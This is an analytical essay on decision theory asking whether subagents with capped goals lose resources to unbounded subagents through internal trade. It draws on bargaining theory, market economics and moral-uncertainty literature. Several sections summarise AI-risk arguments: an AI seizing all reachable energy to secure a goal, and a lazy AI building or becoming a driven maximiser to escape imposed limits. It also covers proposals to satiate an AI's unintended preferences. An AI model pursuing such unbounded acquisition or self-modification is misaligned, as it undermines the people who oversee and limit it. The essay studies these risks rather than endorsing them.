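# Whether Subagents with Capped Goals Lose Out to Unbounded Ones in Internal Trade

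## Subagents, caps and trade inside one agent

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal. In the standard model, the agent has one utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility. A rival model treats the agent as a group of subagents, each with its own goal and some influence over what the whole agent does. The subagents reach decisions by internal trade, which means exchanging resources, votes or promises.

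Goals differ in how many resources they can use. A subagent that wants a warm house has little use for a thousandth ton of firewood, while one that wants to plant as many trees as possible can always use more land. If both belong to one agent, the first may give its spare resources to the second, since it loses almost nothing by doing so. After enough such trades, the whole agent might act as though planting as many trees as possible were its only goal. Whether this would happen and what could prevent it are open questions.

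Hardly anyone has written directly about trade between capped and unbounded subagents. Agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), the theory of moral uncertainty and the economics of markets each provide some of the tools needed. Those tools were developed for other purposes, so applying them to capped goals takes an inference at almost every step.

### Why model one agent as several

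Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described intelligence as emerging from many interacting agents, a "society of mind". *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) looks for something similar in language models. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and to ordinary models, and had another model label the resulting text. Controlling for text length, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 shifted perspective about 21 percentage points more often than its ordinary counterpart and reconciled conflicting views about 19 points more often. Base models also picked up these conversational habits when they were rewarded only for right answers in the right format. This is decent evidence of internal disagreement but much weaker evidence of subagents that could trade, because a voice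 that objects to a step in a chemistry problem need not own anything or have goals that outlast the problem.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, on the assumption that an agent predicts what it aims to bring about. They measure a subagent's welfare by the logarithm of the probability it gave to an outcome. To combine subagents, they raise each distribution to the power of its weight, multiply the results together and rescale. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the combined distribution than under its own. With only two possible outcomes, any combination of two differing subagents that helps one hurts the other. With three or more, some groups can combine so that every member gains, but for others no choice of weights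 benefits every member. The model contains no resources that a subagent could hold, save or give away.

Moral philosophers arrived at the same picture by asking how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as players who bargain over what the person does. They stress that the bargaining is a metaphor, and they tentatively conclude that a version of the older method, which averages the theories' verdicts weighted by how likely each theory is to be true, works better. Their definitions are still useful here.

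### A committee in which every member has a veto

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) makes the most general argument for subagents, using the example of an agent choosing pizza toppings. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it has. No single utility function can represent that last behavior, but a committee of two subagents can. One cares only about pepperoni, the other only about mushroom, and each can veto any change that lowers its own utility.

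The committee's preferences are incomplete because it neither ranks pepperoni against mushroom nor treats them as equally good. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes indifference from a gap in preferences by making one option slightly better. An indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, whereas an agent with a gap may still have no preference. In Thornley's example, someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Likewise, if the committee holds pepperoni, it won't switch to a slightly larger mushroom pizza, because the pepperoni member still vetoes the swap.

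The veto prevents a swindler from profiting by leading such an agent round a circle of trades and collecting a fee on the way. Every trade the committee accepts leaves each member at least as well off as before, so after any number of trades no member is worse off than at the start. A fee that mattered to any member would lower that member's utility at some step, and the member would block that step.

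A distinction from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) clarifies the limits of that guarantee. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Vetoes make a committee unexploitable, but they can also block each step toward an outcome every member would welcome. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that members would therefore sign contracts waiving some vetoes, which would undo the 2019 conclusion.

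The committee's final pizza depends on the order of the offers. If it starts with plain cheese and is offered pepperoni, the pepperoni member gains and the mushroom member loses nothing, so the trade goes through. A later offer of mushroom alone then fails. If the two offers come in the reverse order, the same committee ends up with mushroom.

Wentworth extends the point to financial markets. Two markets can have identical prices and still respond differently to the next offer, because wealth is distributed differently among their traders. This distribution is a hidden state shaped by past trades. On his account, a market has no preference between distributions, since its traders never spontaneously decide to redistribute their wealth among themselves.

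That last remark holds for traders who always want more, but not for a subagent whose capped goal is already met. Such a subagent loses nothing by giving away what it can't use, so it has no grounds for a veto, and the redistribution can go through under the committee's rule. This is an inference from Wentworth's model, as Wentworth does not discuss capped goals.

Wentworth argues that a committee of this sort can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The minimum number of members is called the "order dimension" of the preferences, and it is finite whenever the number of options is finite. A more general limit of the model is that this result only describes behaviour. An agent can act exactly like a committee without containing separate parts that hold resources, and Wentworth offers the claim that human minds do contain negotiating parts as a hypothesis to test.

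### Capped and unbounded goals

Let x stand for the units of resources that a subagent has for its own goal. A capped subagent gains nothing, or almost nothing, from units beyond some amount. An unbounded subagent always gains from more. Three functions cover the cases:

| Units held (x) | Hard cap: min(x, 10) | Soft cap: 1 − e^(−x/10) | Unbounded: x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.393 | 5 |
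| 10 | 10 | 0.632 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.865 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.993 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 | 100 |

With the hard cap, the eleventh unit is worth nothing, so whatever the subagent holds beyond ten units is surplus. With the soft cap, utility keeps rising but never reaches 1. The subagent always prefers to have another unit, but the fifty-first is worth only about 1/148 as much as the first, so surplus is a matter of degree. In trade, a hard-capped subagent can give away its surplus without losing any utility, while a soft-capped one always loses a little and so has a reason to ask for something in return.

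The soft cap comes from the economics of risk, where it is called constant absolute risk aversion. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, recommends the same function as a target for training AI systems, though on a different scale. In its running example, an AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. On the scale used here, a soft-capped subagent would prefer seven units for certain to a 50% chance of unlimited resources.

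Forethought also argues that reasoning would not lead an agent with such preferences to give them up. The preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit the agent through a cycle of trades, and repeating a gamble many times does not make it more attractive. That seems right for an agent with a single utility function, but it leaves open what happens when the soft cap belongs to one subagent among several. Every subagent could keep its own preferences while the behaviour of the whole agent drifted.

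The columns of the table do not share a unit. The soft cap tops out at 1 and the unbounded goal reaches 100, but either function multiplied by a thousand would describe the same preferences, so the table does not show that the unbounded subagent cares more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the corresponding point about moral theories, that nothing in the model fixes a common zero or scale. The subagents can trade without comparing how much they care, since each only has to rank its own outcomes.

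### Having enough, objecting to growth, and obeying a rule

People use the word "cap" for several different things, and can easily shift from arguing about one to arguing about another. Suppose a couple, Ana and Ben, share a house. Ana wants one shelf for her books, and Ben would gladly fill every wall with records. Once Ana has her shelf, she has enough, and her wish gives her no reason to object if Ben fills the rest of the house. If she instead wanted an uncluttered house, she would mind each new crate of records, even while her own shelf was half empty. A lease that limits the amount of furniture is a third kind of cap, which binds both of them whatever they want.

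In the notation above, Ana's wish for a shelf depends on her own holding, x, and levels off at some point. Her wish for an uncluttered house depends on the total, X, and falls as X rises. The clause in the lease rules out certain outcomes, such as every outcome with X above 100, so it is a whole-agent limit (a limit on what the entire agent acquires or does) rather than a utility function. A subagent that objects to growth would vote for such a limit, but one that merely has enough has no particular reason to.

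Counting other parties' resources as one's own does not close this gap. Forethought considers an AI that runs as many copies and asks how much each copy cares about payments to the others. At one extreme, a copy is indifferent to whether another copy gets $5. At the other, it values that $5 as much as $5 for itself. A capped copy of the second kind would reach its cap sooner, because the others' wealth counts towards it. But its utility would only flatten as the total grew, never fall, so it would have no reason to veto further growth.

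### The running example and the question

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and two subagents, one capped and one unbounded, that start with 50 each. The even split has a precedent in work on moral uncertainty. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes internal negotiators who receive resources in proportion to the person's confidence in the theory each represents, so a 50/50 split corresponds to equal confidence.

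The disagreement point is what each subagent gets if they make no deal. A trade is a Pareto improvement over this point if it makes at least one subagent better off and none worse off. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain that a proposed agreement is a contender only if it leaves no party below the disagreement point, and that a party with little to gain from agreement bargains from a stronger position. A capped subagent is such a party because it is hard to tempt, even though it can easily part with its surplus.

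What happens without a deal is largely a matter of fact between two firms, but it may not be inside one agent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the no-deal outcome without choosing one. The agent might do nothing, each party might get the available outcome it considers worst, or a lottery might put one party in charge of everything, with each party's odds matching its weight. The running example uses a simpler rule, in which each subagent spends its 50 units on its own goal. The hard-capped subagent then gets a utility of 10 (a soft-capped one would get 0.993) and the unbounded subagent gets 50.

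This choice affects how well each subagent can expect to do. Under a fair lottery for control of all 100 units, the hard-capped subagent would have an expected utility of 5 instead of 10, assuming that an unbounded winner leaves it nothing. The unbounded subagent would expect between 50 and 95, depending on what a capped winner did with the 90 units it didn't need. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that their lottery is not well defined when a party has several options tied for best, and a hard-capped subagent with 100 units to divide always does. Giving each subagent its own property avoids this problem but assumes that the capped subagent securely controls resources it does not need.

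With the hard cap, 40 units are unused at the disagreement point. The questions are what the two subagents do with them and whether, after many rounds of trade and growth, the agent as a whole still behaves as if any subagent's goal were capped.

One view is that a single unbounded subagent ends up controlling the agent, because capped subagents keep trading away influence they do not value and never have a reason to get it back.

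Another view is that the trades will happen, but that capped subagents gain from them too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a cosmic example, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, get all the other galaxies. Both groups come close to the best future they can imagine. On this view, an agent can devote nearly all its resources to an unbounded goal without any capped subagent losing out.

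The last view is that agreed rules can keep a cap in force. Subagents that foresee the outcome of trade could agree on contract terms or veto rights early, while the capped subagent still has something the unbounded one wants.

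## The view that one unbounded subagent ends up directing the agent

In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that one uncapped goal is enough to keep an AI wanting more resources, even if its other goals are capped. They write about a single AI with many preferences and do not discuss subagents or trade. Their example of a capped goal is getting enough oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile canisters. A wish to improve the world is uncapped, since there is usually something left to improve. Someone with both wishes will always have a use for more resources, however much oxygen they have.

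An agent that spends x units on a capped goal and y units on an unbounded one might have the utility function min(x, 10) + y. Its utility rises with every unit of y, and adding a hundred more capped terms would not change that. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can't be fully satisfied.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), which imagines a utility function with a hundred pieces. If each piece independently had a 5% chance of being unbounded, the chance that at least one was unbounded would be 99.4%. The numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the pieces being independent. If one training process tended to make all the pieces capped or all of them unbounded, having a hundred of them would matter much less.

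### Three ways never to have enough

An agent may have a goal that can never be fully satisfied, as in the sum above. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe two ways even an agent with only capped goals could want unlimited resources.

One of these is uncertainty. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* argues that utility maximisers tend to want control of everything, but makes an exception for easily satiable utility functions. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why that exception may be narrow. It describes an AI with a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a second car adds no utility. But the AI still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, so it has a reason to use more resources to check the paint. If one more erg (a very small unit of energy) can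 improve every plan, the AI will use all the energy it can reach.

An AI that wants to protect something until the end of time might also gather matter and build defences against aliens who could arrive millions of years from now. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an AI that cares only about keeping one car red could spend resources both on making sure the car is red and on stopping anyone from ever painting it blue.

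All three routes lead to an agent that always wants more, but an agent can always want more without its unbounded subagent being in charge. Showing that this subagent is in charge also requires an argument about how the subagents divide what they have.

### Solving the running example

In the earlier example, the agent has 100 units, split evenly between a hard-capped subagent that needs 10 and an unbounded one. If there is no risk and the capped subagent ends up with x units, its utility is min(x, 10) and the unbounded subagent's is 100 − x.

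When x is above 10, moving the excess to the unbounded subagent helps it without hurting the capped one. When x is below 10, the capped subagent would refuse the deal because it is worse off than at the disagreement point, where its utility was 10. The 10/90 division, where x = 10, is therefore the only one that wastes nothing and leaves neither subagent worse off than with no deal.

Research on markets gives this solution some support. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) describes a "thrifty" equilibrium, in which each buyer chooses the cheapest of the bundles it likes best. In the markets it studies, where buyers have fixed budgets, such equilibria always exist and are Pareto efficient (nobody can gain without someone else losing). A thrifty capped subagent would take ten units and leave the rest. But thrift is an extra condition, and *Fairness and efficiency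 for probabilistic allocations with participation constraints* (2019) notes that an equilibrium with satiated agents may be inefficient if they spend more than they need to.

The capped subagent's ten units are 10% of 100 units, 1% of 1,000 and 0.001% of a million. The rest serve the unbounded goal. Someone who watched the agent spend a million units would have trouble noticing that it also had the capped goal.

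Trading and maximising a weighted sum can allocate the first ten units differently. Suppose the agent maximised k × min(x, 10) + (100 − x), where x is the number of units given to the capped goal and k is that goal's weight. If k is above 1, the capped goal again gets 10 units and the unbounded goal gets 90. If k is below 1, the capped goal gets nothing, because each unit adds more to the sum when it goes to the unbounded goal. In the trading model, the capped subagent keeps its ten units whatever the weights, because it owned them from the start.

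That protection matters because an unbounded subagent has a use for those ten units too. Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and notes that Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich. By the same reasoning, an unbounded subagent with 999,990 units would still want the last ten. Gifts in this model can therefore go only from the capped subagent to the unbounded one.

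### A gift rather than a sale

A trade normally happens because both sides gain. Here the capped subagent has all it wants with or without its 40 spare units. It can give them away, but nothing the other subagent offers in return can make it better off.

Economists have found the same problem in markets where buyers can be satiated. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices*, distinguish two tests of whether an allocation is stable. An allocation is in the weak core if no group can trade among themselves in a way that makes every member better off, and in the strong core if no group can make even one member better off without harming another. Satiated agents can never join a group in which every member strictly gains, so their surplus may stay with them in a weak-core allocation. But they are willing to pass it on, which can make the same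 allocation fail the strong-core test.

In the running example, the strong core contains only the 10/90 division, while the weak core contains every division that gives the capped subagent between 10 and 50 units, including the original 50/50 split. So the case for a takeover depends on what a subagent does when it is indifferent. The veto committee permits the capped subagent to transfer the 40 units it has no use for, but the subagent has no reason to seek out another that could use them.

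Prices don't always settle who gets what. Braverman and colleagues recount a three-agent example from Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979). Each agent starts with a third of a unit of good A and two thirds of a unit of good B, and each must end up with exactly one unit in total. Two of them value A twice as much as B, while the third values only B. If A costs more than B, the first two can't afford more A than they started with, and the third agent's share of A goes unsold. If A costs the same as B or less, the first two each want a whole unit of A, and there is only one, so no price balances supply and demand. The solution is to give the third agent a full unit of B and let the other two split A, but those two can afford half a unit each only if they receive the money that the third agent has no use for.

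Dreze and Aumann (1986), in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices*, call such payments dividends and show that dividends can support any Pareto optimal allocation, so the idea of dividends alone does not determine who gets the surplus. This is a problem for the claim that a single subagent takes over. If an agent had one capped subagent and two unbounded ones, the unbounded ones might split the surplus, with neither in sole charge.

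Allouch and Le Van (2008), in *Walras and dividends equilibrium with possibly satiated consumers*, point out that dividends require a social planner, which is costly and fits poorly with the idea of a decentralised market. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an ordinary equilibrium exists without dividends if every consumer could be just as satisfied with some bundle larger than trade could provide. A hard-capped subagent meets this last condition, since it would be as content with 1,000 units as with ten. The running example therefore has an ordinary equilibrium in which both subagents keep their 50 units and the capped one leaves 40 of its units unused.

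Something other than price has to move the surplus, such as a routine that reassigns idle resources. A well-designed agent might have such a routine, since leaving 40% of its resources unused is obviously inefficient. But the routine would come from the agent's design, and bargaining between subagents does not guarantee it.

A capped subagent that doesn't yet have enough still has a reason to trade. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* relies on this when it proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences that are cheap to satisfy, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. An unbounded subagent could make a similar offer to a capped one that had only five units, in exchange for votes or future resources. Once the capped subagent securely held ten, the offer would be worth nothing to it.

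### Goals that are never certain to be met

The argument from uncertainty makes the whole agent more demanding, but it weakens the case for a gift. If the soft cap, 1 − e^(−x/10), is read as the probability that a subagent achieves its goal with x units, the subagent succeeds 99.3% of the time with 50 units and 99.75% with 60. Every ten extra units cut the remaining risk of failure by about 63%. Reaching 99.9% takes 69 units, and 99.99% takes 92.

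Such a subagent has no surplus. If it gave away 40 of its 50 units, its chance of success would fall to 63.2%, so it would veto the transfer that a hard-capped subagent allows. With one resource, no risk-sharing and nothing else to exchange, the 50/50 split would remain. The agent as a whole would be insatiable, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, but half its resources would go to the capped goal.

Defence has the same effect. If the ten units wear out every year and need replacing, a stock of 50 lasts five years, and a subagent that wants to protect something forever would see the other 40 as a reserve. So a capped goal can make a subagent want more resources or be willing to give them away, but we can't count the same units as both reserve and surplus.

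This objection has less force when resources are plentiful. A soft-capped subagent with 500 units fails about twice in 10²² attempts. It would still rather keep each unit than give it away, but it would trade hundreds of them for another kind of tiny benefit, such as protection against bad luck when the agent's resources are uncertain.

Weighted addition also favours the unbounded goal more strongly than trade does here. Suppose the agent spends x units on the soft-capped goal and the rest on the unbounded one, and maximises k(1 − e^(−x/10)) plus the number of units left over. It then spends 10 × ln(k/10) units on the soft-capped goal, if k is above 10 and it has that many. With k = 1,000, this is about 46 units, whether the agent has 100 units or a million. Multiplying k by ten adds only about 23 more. The soft-capped goal's share therefore shrinks as the agent's total grows, even though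 the goal is never certain to be achieved.

### Subagents that settle for good enough

Delegation is another route to control. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. *Can we just make it lazy?*, another of the book's online resources, describes a very lazy person who can easily create a hard-working servant. Creating the servant may be the easiest way to get the job done. A lazy AI might likewise build a more driven AI or modify itself to become one.

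*Satisficers want to become maximisers* makes the same case more formally, and a commenter supplies an example. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, but she gets ten if she turns that down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which misses her target. She can meet the target by becoming a maximiser before the game starts, because she would then hold out for ten and expect nine.

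A capped subagent could similarly let an unbounded one manage its resources in return for its ten units. This is an inference, since these sources discuss whole agents. Unlike the gift, this arrangement gives the capped subagent a reason to give up control of its resources, at least while its ten units are not yet secure. It is also riskier, because the manager may later decide not to hand over the units.

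Some modest goals don't lead there. Another commenter describes an agent that wants more than 8 paperclips but fewer than 11. It would refuse to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would make too many. In the terms used earlier, this agent objects to growth rather than merely having enough.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares call their argument about adding preferences a simplification of a claim about planning. The claim is that a mind that pushes towards a goal has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes only a little and avoids creating anything that pushes harder. They predict that training an AI to be lazy would produce a superficial patch that would fail once the AI became superintelligent. If they are right, a capped subagent might not stay capped long enough for the terms of trade to matter. But a model of subagents with fixed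 goals can't test this prediction, which is about what training produces.

### If goals do not simply add up

Much of the argument holds without weighted addition, as long as the agent prefers every Pareto improvement. The agent can give any extra unit to the unbounded subagent without leaving the others worse off, so it always prefers to have more, provided no subagent objects to growth. This applies even to the veto committee, which never weighs one member's gain against another's loss.

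Under a different rule, one capped subagent is enough to cap the whole agent's utility. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggests scoring an agent with two targets by the smaller of the amounts by which it exceeds them. Suppose the capped subagent's target is a utility of 10 and the unbounded one's is 50. The capped subagent can never exceed its target, so the combined score can never rise above zero. With 100 units to divide, any split that gives the capped subagent at least 10 and the unbounded one at least 50 reaches that maximum, and more units would add nothing.

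Some researchers want to avoid utility functions. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* explores agents that aim to meet set aspirations without maximising anything, so there is no sum for an unbounded term to dominate. In a discussion of *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, one commenter defends expected utility theory as the best available theory of rational agents, and compares dropping its conclusions to throwing out Newton's predictions because his theory of gravity has gaps. Another replies that it describes humans, states and corporations badly and has trouble with agents made of parts. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI's preferences would modify and distort one another. If so, a sum of separate terms is at best a rough model of the AIs they describe.

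Changing the rule may still not restrain the unbounded subagent. An agent that takes the smaller of the two excesses is indifferent between stopping at 100 units and acquiring a million, so it has no reason to seek the extra units itself or to stop a subagent from seeking them.

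## The view that capped subagents gain from the same trades

A capped subagent that already has enough gains nothing by trading away its surplus. But before it knows whether it will have enough, it can promise any surplus to another subagent in return for help if it falls short. A puzzle about the size of the universe illustrates how such deals could leave subagents with modest goals in control.

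Suppose Tom and Eve think the universe is equally likely to support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or at least 3^^^3, a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the next few years. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large.

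On average, Tom loses $450,000 and Eve gains the same amount. Tom still wants the deal as long as a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one, and he thinks the true ratio is far higher. Eve wants it because a dollar buys her the same things in either universe.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, posed this puzzle in 2014 as a problem for the "moral parliament", a model of moral uncertainty proposed by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. In the model, each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. Delegates who care about vast futures would sell their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Today's best guess in cosmology is that our universe is small, so delegates with modest concerns would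 now control the parliament.

Dai's later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* concludes that someone who should have made such a deal might rationally act as if they had. It also concedes that a total utilitarian may not accept this. The conclusion is strange, since it implies that a person who still cares about the far future should care less because of a bargain that never took place.

Eve is impatient and selfish, but she isn't strictly a capped subagent, because she could always enjoy another dollar. The deal works because resources matter much more to Tom in one universe than in the other, while they matter equally to Eve in both.

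A personal duty comes closer to a true cap. Suppose that on one moral theory, all that matters is that you never lie or steal. You can fulfil that duty completely whether you run a country or a corner shop, so more power adds nothing. On a second theory, your total effect on the world matters. Representatives of the two theories bargain before they know how influential you will be.

If influence is lognormally distributed, so that a few people have far more than everyone else, the least influential 75% of people could account for 75% of the duty's value but only about 38% of the total impact. (This assumes that the logarithm of influence has a standard deviation of just under 1.) If the two representatives shared control equally at every level of influence, each would get half of what it values. If the duty's representative instead took control of the bottom 75% and the impact representative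 took the top 25%, the first would get 75% of what it values and the second about 62%.

Under this bargain, ordinary people would keep their promises, while leaders would maximise welfare and give little weight to their own lies. The unbounded subagent would direct anyone who became powerful, as expected on the takeover view, but the bounded subagent would have gained something in return. In the largest universes, a subagent that values resources more than proportionally to their amount could outbid one that values them in proportion.

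### Insurance against a poor state

In the running example, suppose the agent will have 100 units with probability 0.9 (the rich state) and 10 units with probability 0.1 (the poor state). Each of the two subagents owns half of whatever arrives, and one has a hard cap of 10.

Without a contract, the capped subagent has 50 units in the rich state, of which it can use 10, and 5 in the poor state. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. The unbounded subagent expects 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 5 = 45.5. Suppose they agree in advance that the capped subagent will hand over 40 units in the rich state and receive 5 in the poor one. The capped subagent then has 10 units in both states, for an expected utility of 10. The unbounded subagent has 90 units in the rich state and none in the poor one, for an expected utility of 81.

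| Arrangement | Capped subagent's units, rich state | Capped subagent's units, poor state | Its expected utility | Unbounded subagent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract, surplus left idle | 50 | 5 | 9.5 | 45.5 |
| No contract, surplus given away once the rich state arrives | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 81.5 |
| Insurance contract | 10 | 10 | 10 | 81 |

The capped subagent loses nothing by giving up 40 units in exchange for five, and the contract gives it the highest utility it can ever have. It gives far more than the unbounded subagent needed to break even. Handing over the five units lowers the unbounded subagent's expected utility by only 0.5, which 0.56 units in the rich state would have offset.

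In the poor state, the agent spends everything on the capped goal, and an observer would see no sign of the unbounded one, as in the puzzle about the small universe. But the poor state has only a one in ten chance of occurring, and the unbounded subagent receives 81 of the 91 units the agent expects to have. The deal resembles Forethought's division of the galaxies, except that the parties divide possible states of the world instead of regions of space. It supports the claim that capped subagents benefit from trade, but not that trade keeps the whole agent modest.

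As the second row of the table shows, if the unbounded subagent expects to receive the surplus for nothing once the rich state arrives, it can expect 81.5 by waiting. That is more than the contract offers, so it would refuse to sell insurance. The capped subagent can get its five units only if it is willing to leave 40 units idle when there is no contract. It would lose nothing by doing so, which makes the threat credible, but a routine that automatically reassigned idle resources would remove the threat. The contract also requires the unbounded subagent to hand over its last five units when the poor state arrives, so it works only if promises can be enforced.

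The capped subagent also needs a surplus to sell. If it owned only 10% of the resources, it would have ten units in the rich state and one in the poor state. No contract could then make one subagent better off without making the other worse off, because the capped subagent could use all ten of its rich-state units.

The soft cap leads to a more even bargain. A soft-capped subagent would give at most about 16 units for five, not 40. The unbounded subagent would still accept as little as 0.56, so a wide range of deals would suit both. In the riskless case, by contrast, a soft-capped subagent had no reason to trade.

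### Why Nash bargaining picks the full insurance contract

Many contracts would improve on no deal, so the subagents need a way to choose one. The most common method in economics is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) lists the four axioms that together single out this solution. The outcome does not depend on the scale of anyone's utility, and it is Pareto efficient. Parties in identical positions get identical utilities. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome.

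In the insurance example, let r and p be the capped subagent's units in the rich and poor states. If neither is above ten, its expected utility is 0.9r + 0.1p, and the unbounded subagent's is 91 minus that amount. If the capped subagent gains g over its no-deal utility of 9.5, the unbounded one gains 36 − g. The product g(36 − g) rises until g reaches 18, but the cap limits g to 0.5. The solution is therefore g = 0.5, the full insurance contract, with a product of 0.5 × 35.5 = 17.75. If the unbounded subagent offered only one unit in the poor state instead of five, the gains would be 0.1 and 35.9, and the product would fall to 3.59.

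The capped subagent does well because the Nash solution depends on proportional changes in each subagent's gain. Raising the capped subagent's gain from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies it by five and reduces the unbounded subagent's gain by about 1%. Multiplying the unbounded subagent's utility by a million would not change the contract. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the same property to argue that a theory can't dominate a person's decisions just by assigning enormous value to the outcome it favors.

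Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the solution that weights the parties differently, raising each party's gain to the power of the person's credence in the theory that party represents (how likely the person thinks the theory is). If the shares of resources stayed fixed, the capped subagent's weight could fall from 1/2 to 1/72 before the solution gave it less than full insurance.

Under the Nash solution with a soft cap, the capped subagent gives up about 9.5 units in the rich state in exchange for five in the poor one. This leaves it with about 40 of the 100 units in the rich state and all ten in the poor state. The unbounded subagent's expected utility rises from 45.5 to about 53.6, compared with 81 when the cap is hard. How far insurance moves the agent towards the unbounded goal therefore depends heavily on whether the cap is hard or soft.

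Some economists object to the Nash solution itself. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues that the outcome of bargaining should look like a rational decision-maker's choice. She would toss a coin between two outcomes only if she were indifferent between them, but the Nash solution can favour the coin toss over either outcome. This objection doesn't apply to the insurance contract, because the subagents can divide the resources instead of tossing a coin.

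Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a related complaint about the Nash solution. Someone unsure whether to give to poverty relief or animal welfare may want to split the money, but if each theory values every dollar equally, the Nash solution ranks a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum as equal to a split. A hard cap removes that indifference, because a capped subagent does better with half of the 100 units than with a coin toss for all of them.

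### Deciding one thing at a time

The subagents can agree on insurance only if they bargain over both states together. Once the rich state has arrived, the capped subagent has all it can use and gains nothing from a deal. In the poor state, both subagents want all ten units, so a gain for one is a loss for the other.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the general difficulty the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under total utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better, but the decision about the donation matters much more. Under common-sense morality, helping the homeless is slightly better, but the decision about killing matters much more.

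If the theories' representatives bargain over each decision separately, the Nash solution is for Jenny to toss a coin each time. If they bargain over both together, each can give way on the decision it cares less about, so Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. On the example's scale, this outcome is worth 9 to each representative, while two fair coin tosses are worth 0 to each on average.

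Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this counts against the Nash approach. Bargaining over every decision in a lifetime at once is impractical, and any smaller grouping of decisions seems arbitrary. This is one reason they prefer the averaging method, which gives the same answer however the decisions are grouped, provided the theories treat the issues as separable.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the grouping need not be arbitrary. They suggest that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Almost anyone can decide on a combination of Jenny's two choices, though nobody can decide on a complete plan for life. A contract with one clause for a rich state and one for a poor state is no more complicated than Jenny's combination, so by their standard the subagents could agree on it. The subagents would have more trouble insuring against possibilities that the agent hadn't thought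 of.

### Owning a share instead of entering a lottery

The insurance example assumes that each subagent owns half of the resources. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd defends a similar starting point for moral theories. He models each theory as an economic agent that owns a share of the person's resources proportional to her credence in the theory. These agents can spend their shares, trade them or sign contracts. The appropriate action for the person is the sum of what the agents do after trading.

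Someone with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations would therefore split her donations 60/40, unless both representatives preferred another arrangement. Lloyd takes inspiration from markets, where property rights give each person a fair initial share and trade removes waste.

Lloyd objects to using Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's lottery for control as the disagreement point, because it puts cautious parties at a disadvantage. In his example, the health representative has a 60% chance of winning and values any share of the money for its charity at the square root of that share. It would accept 36% for certain instead of the lottery, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The Nash solution then gives health only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose influence because it is averse to risk.

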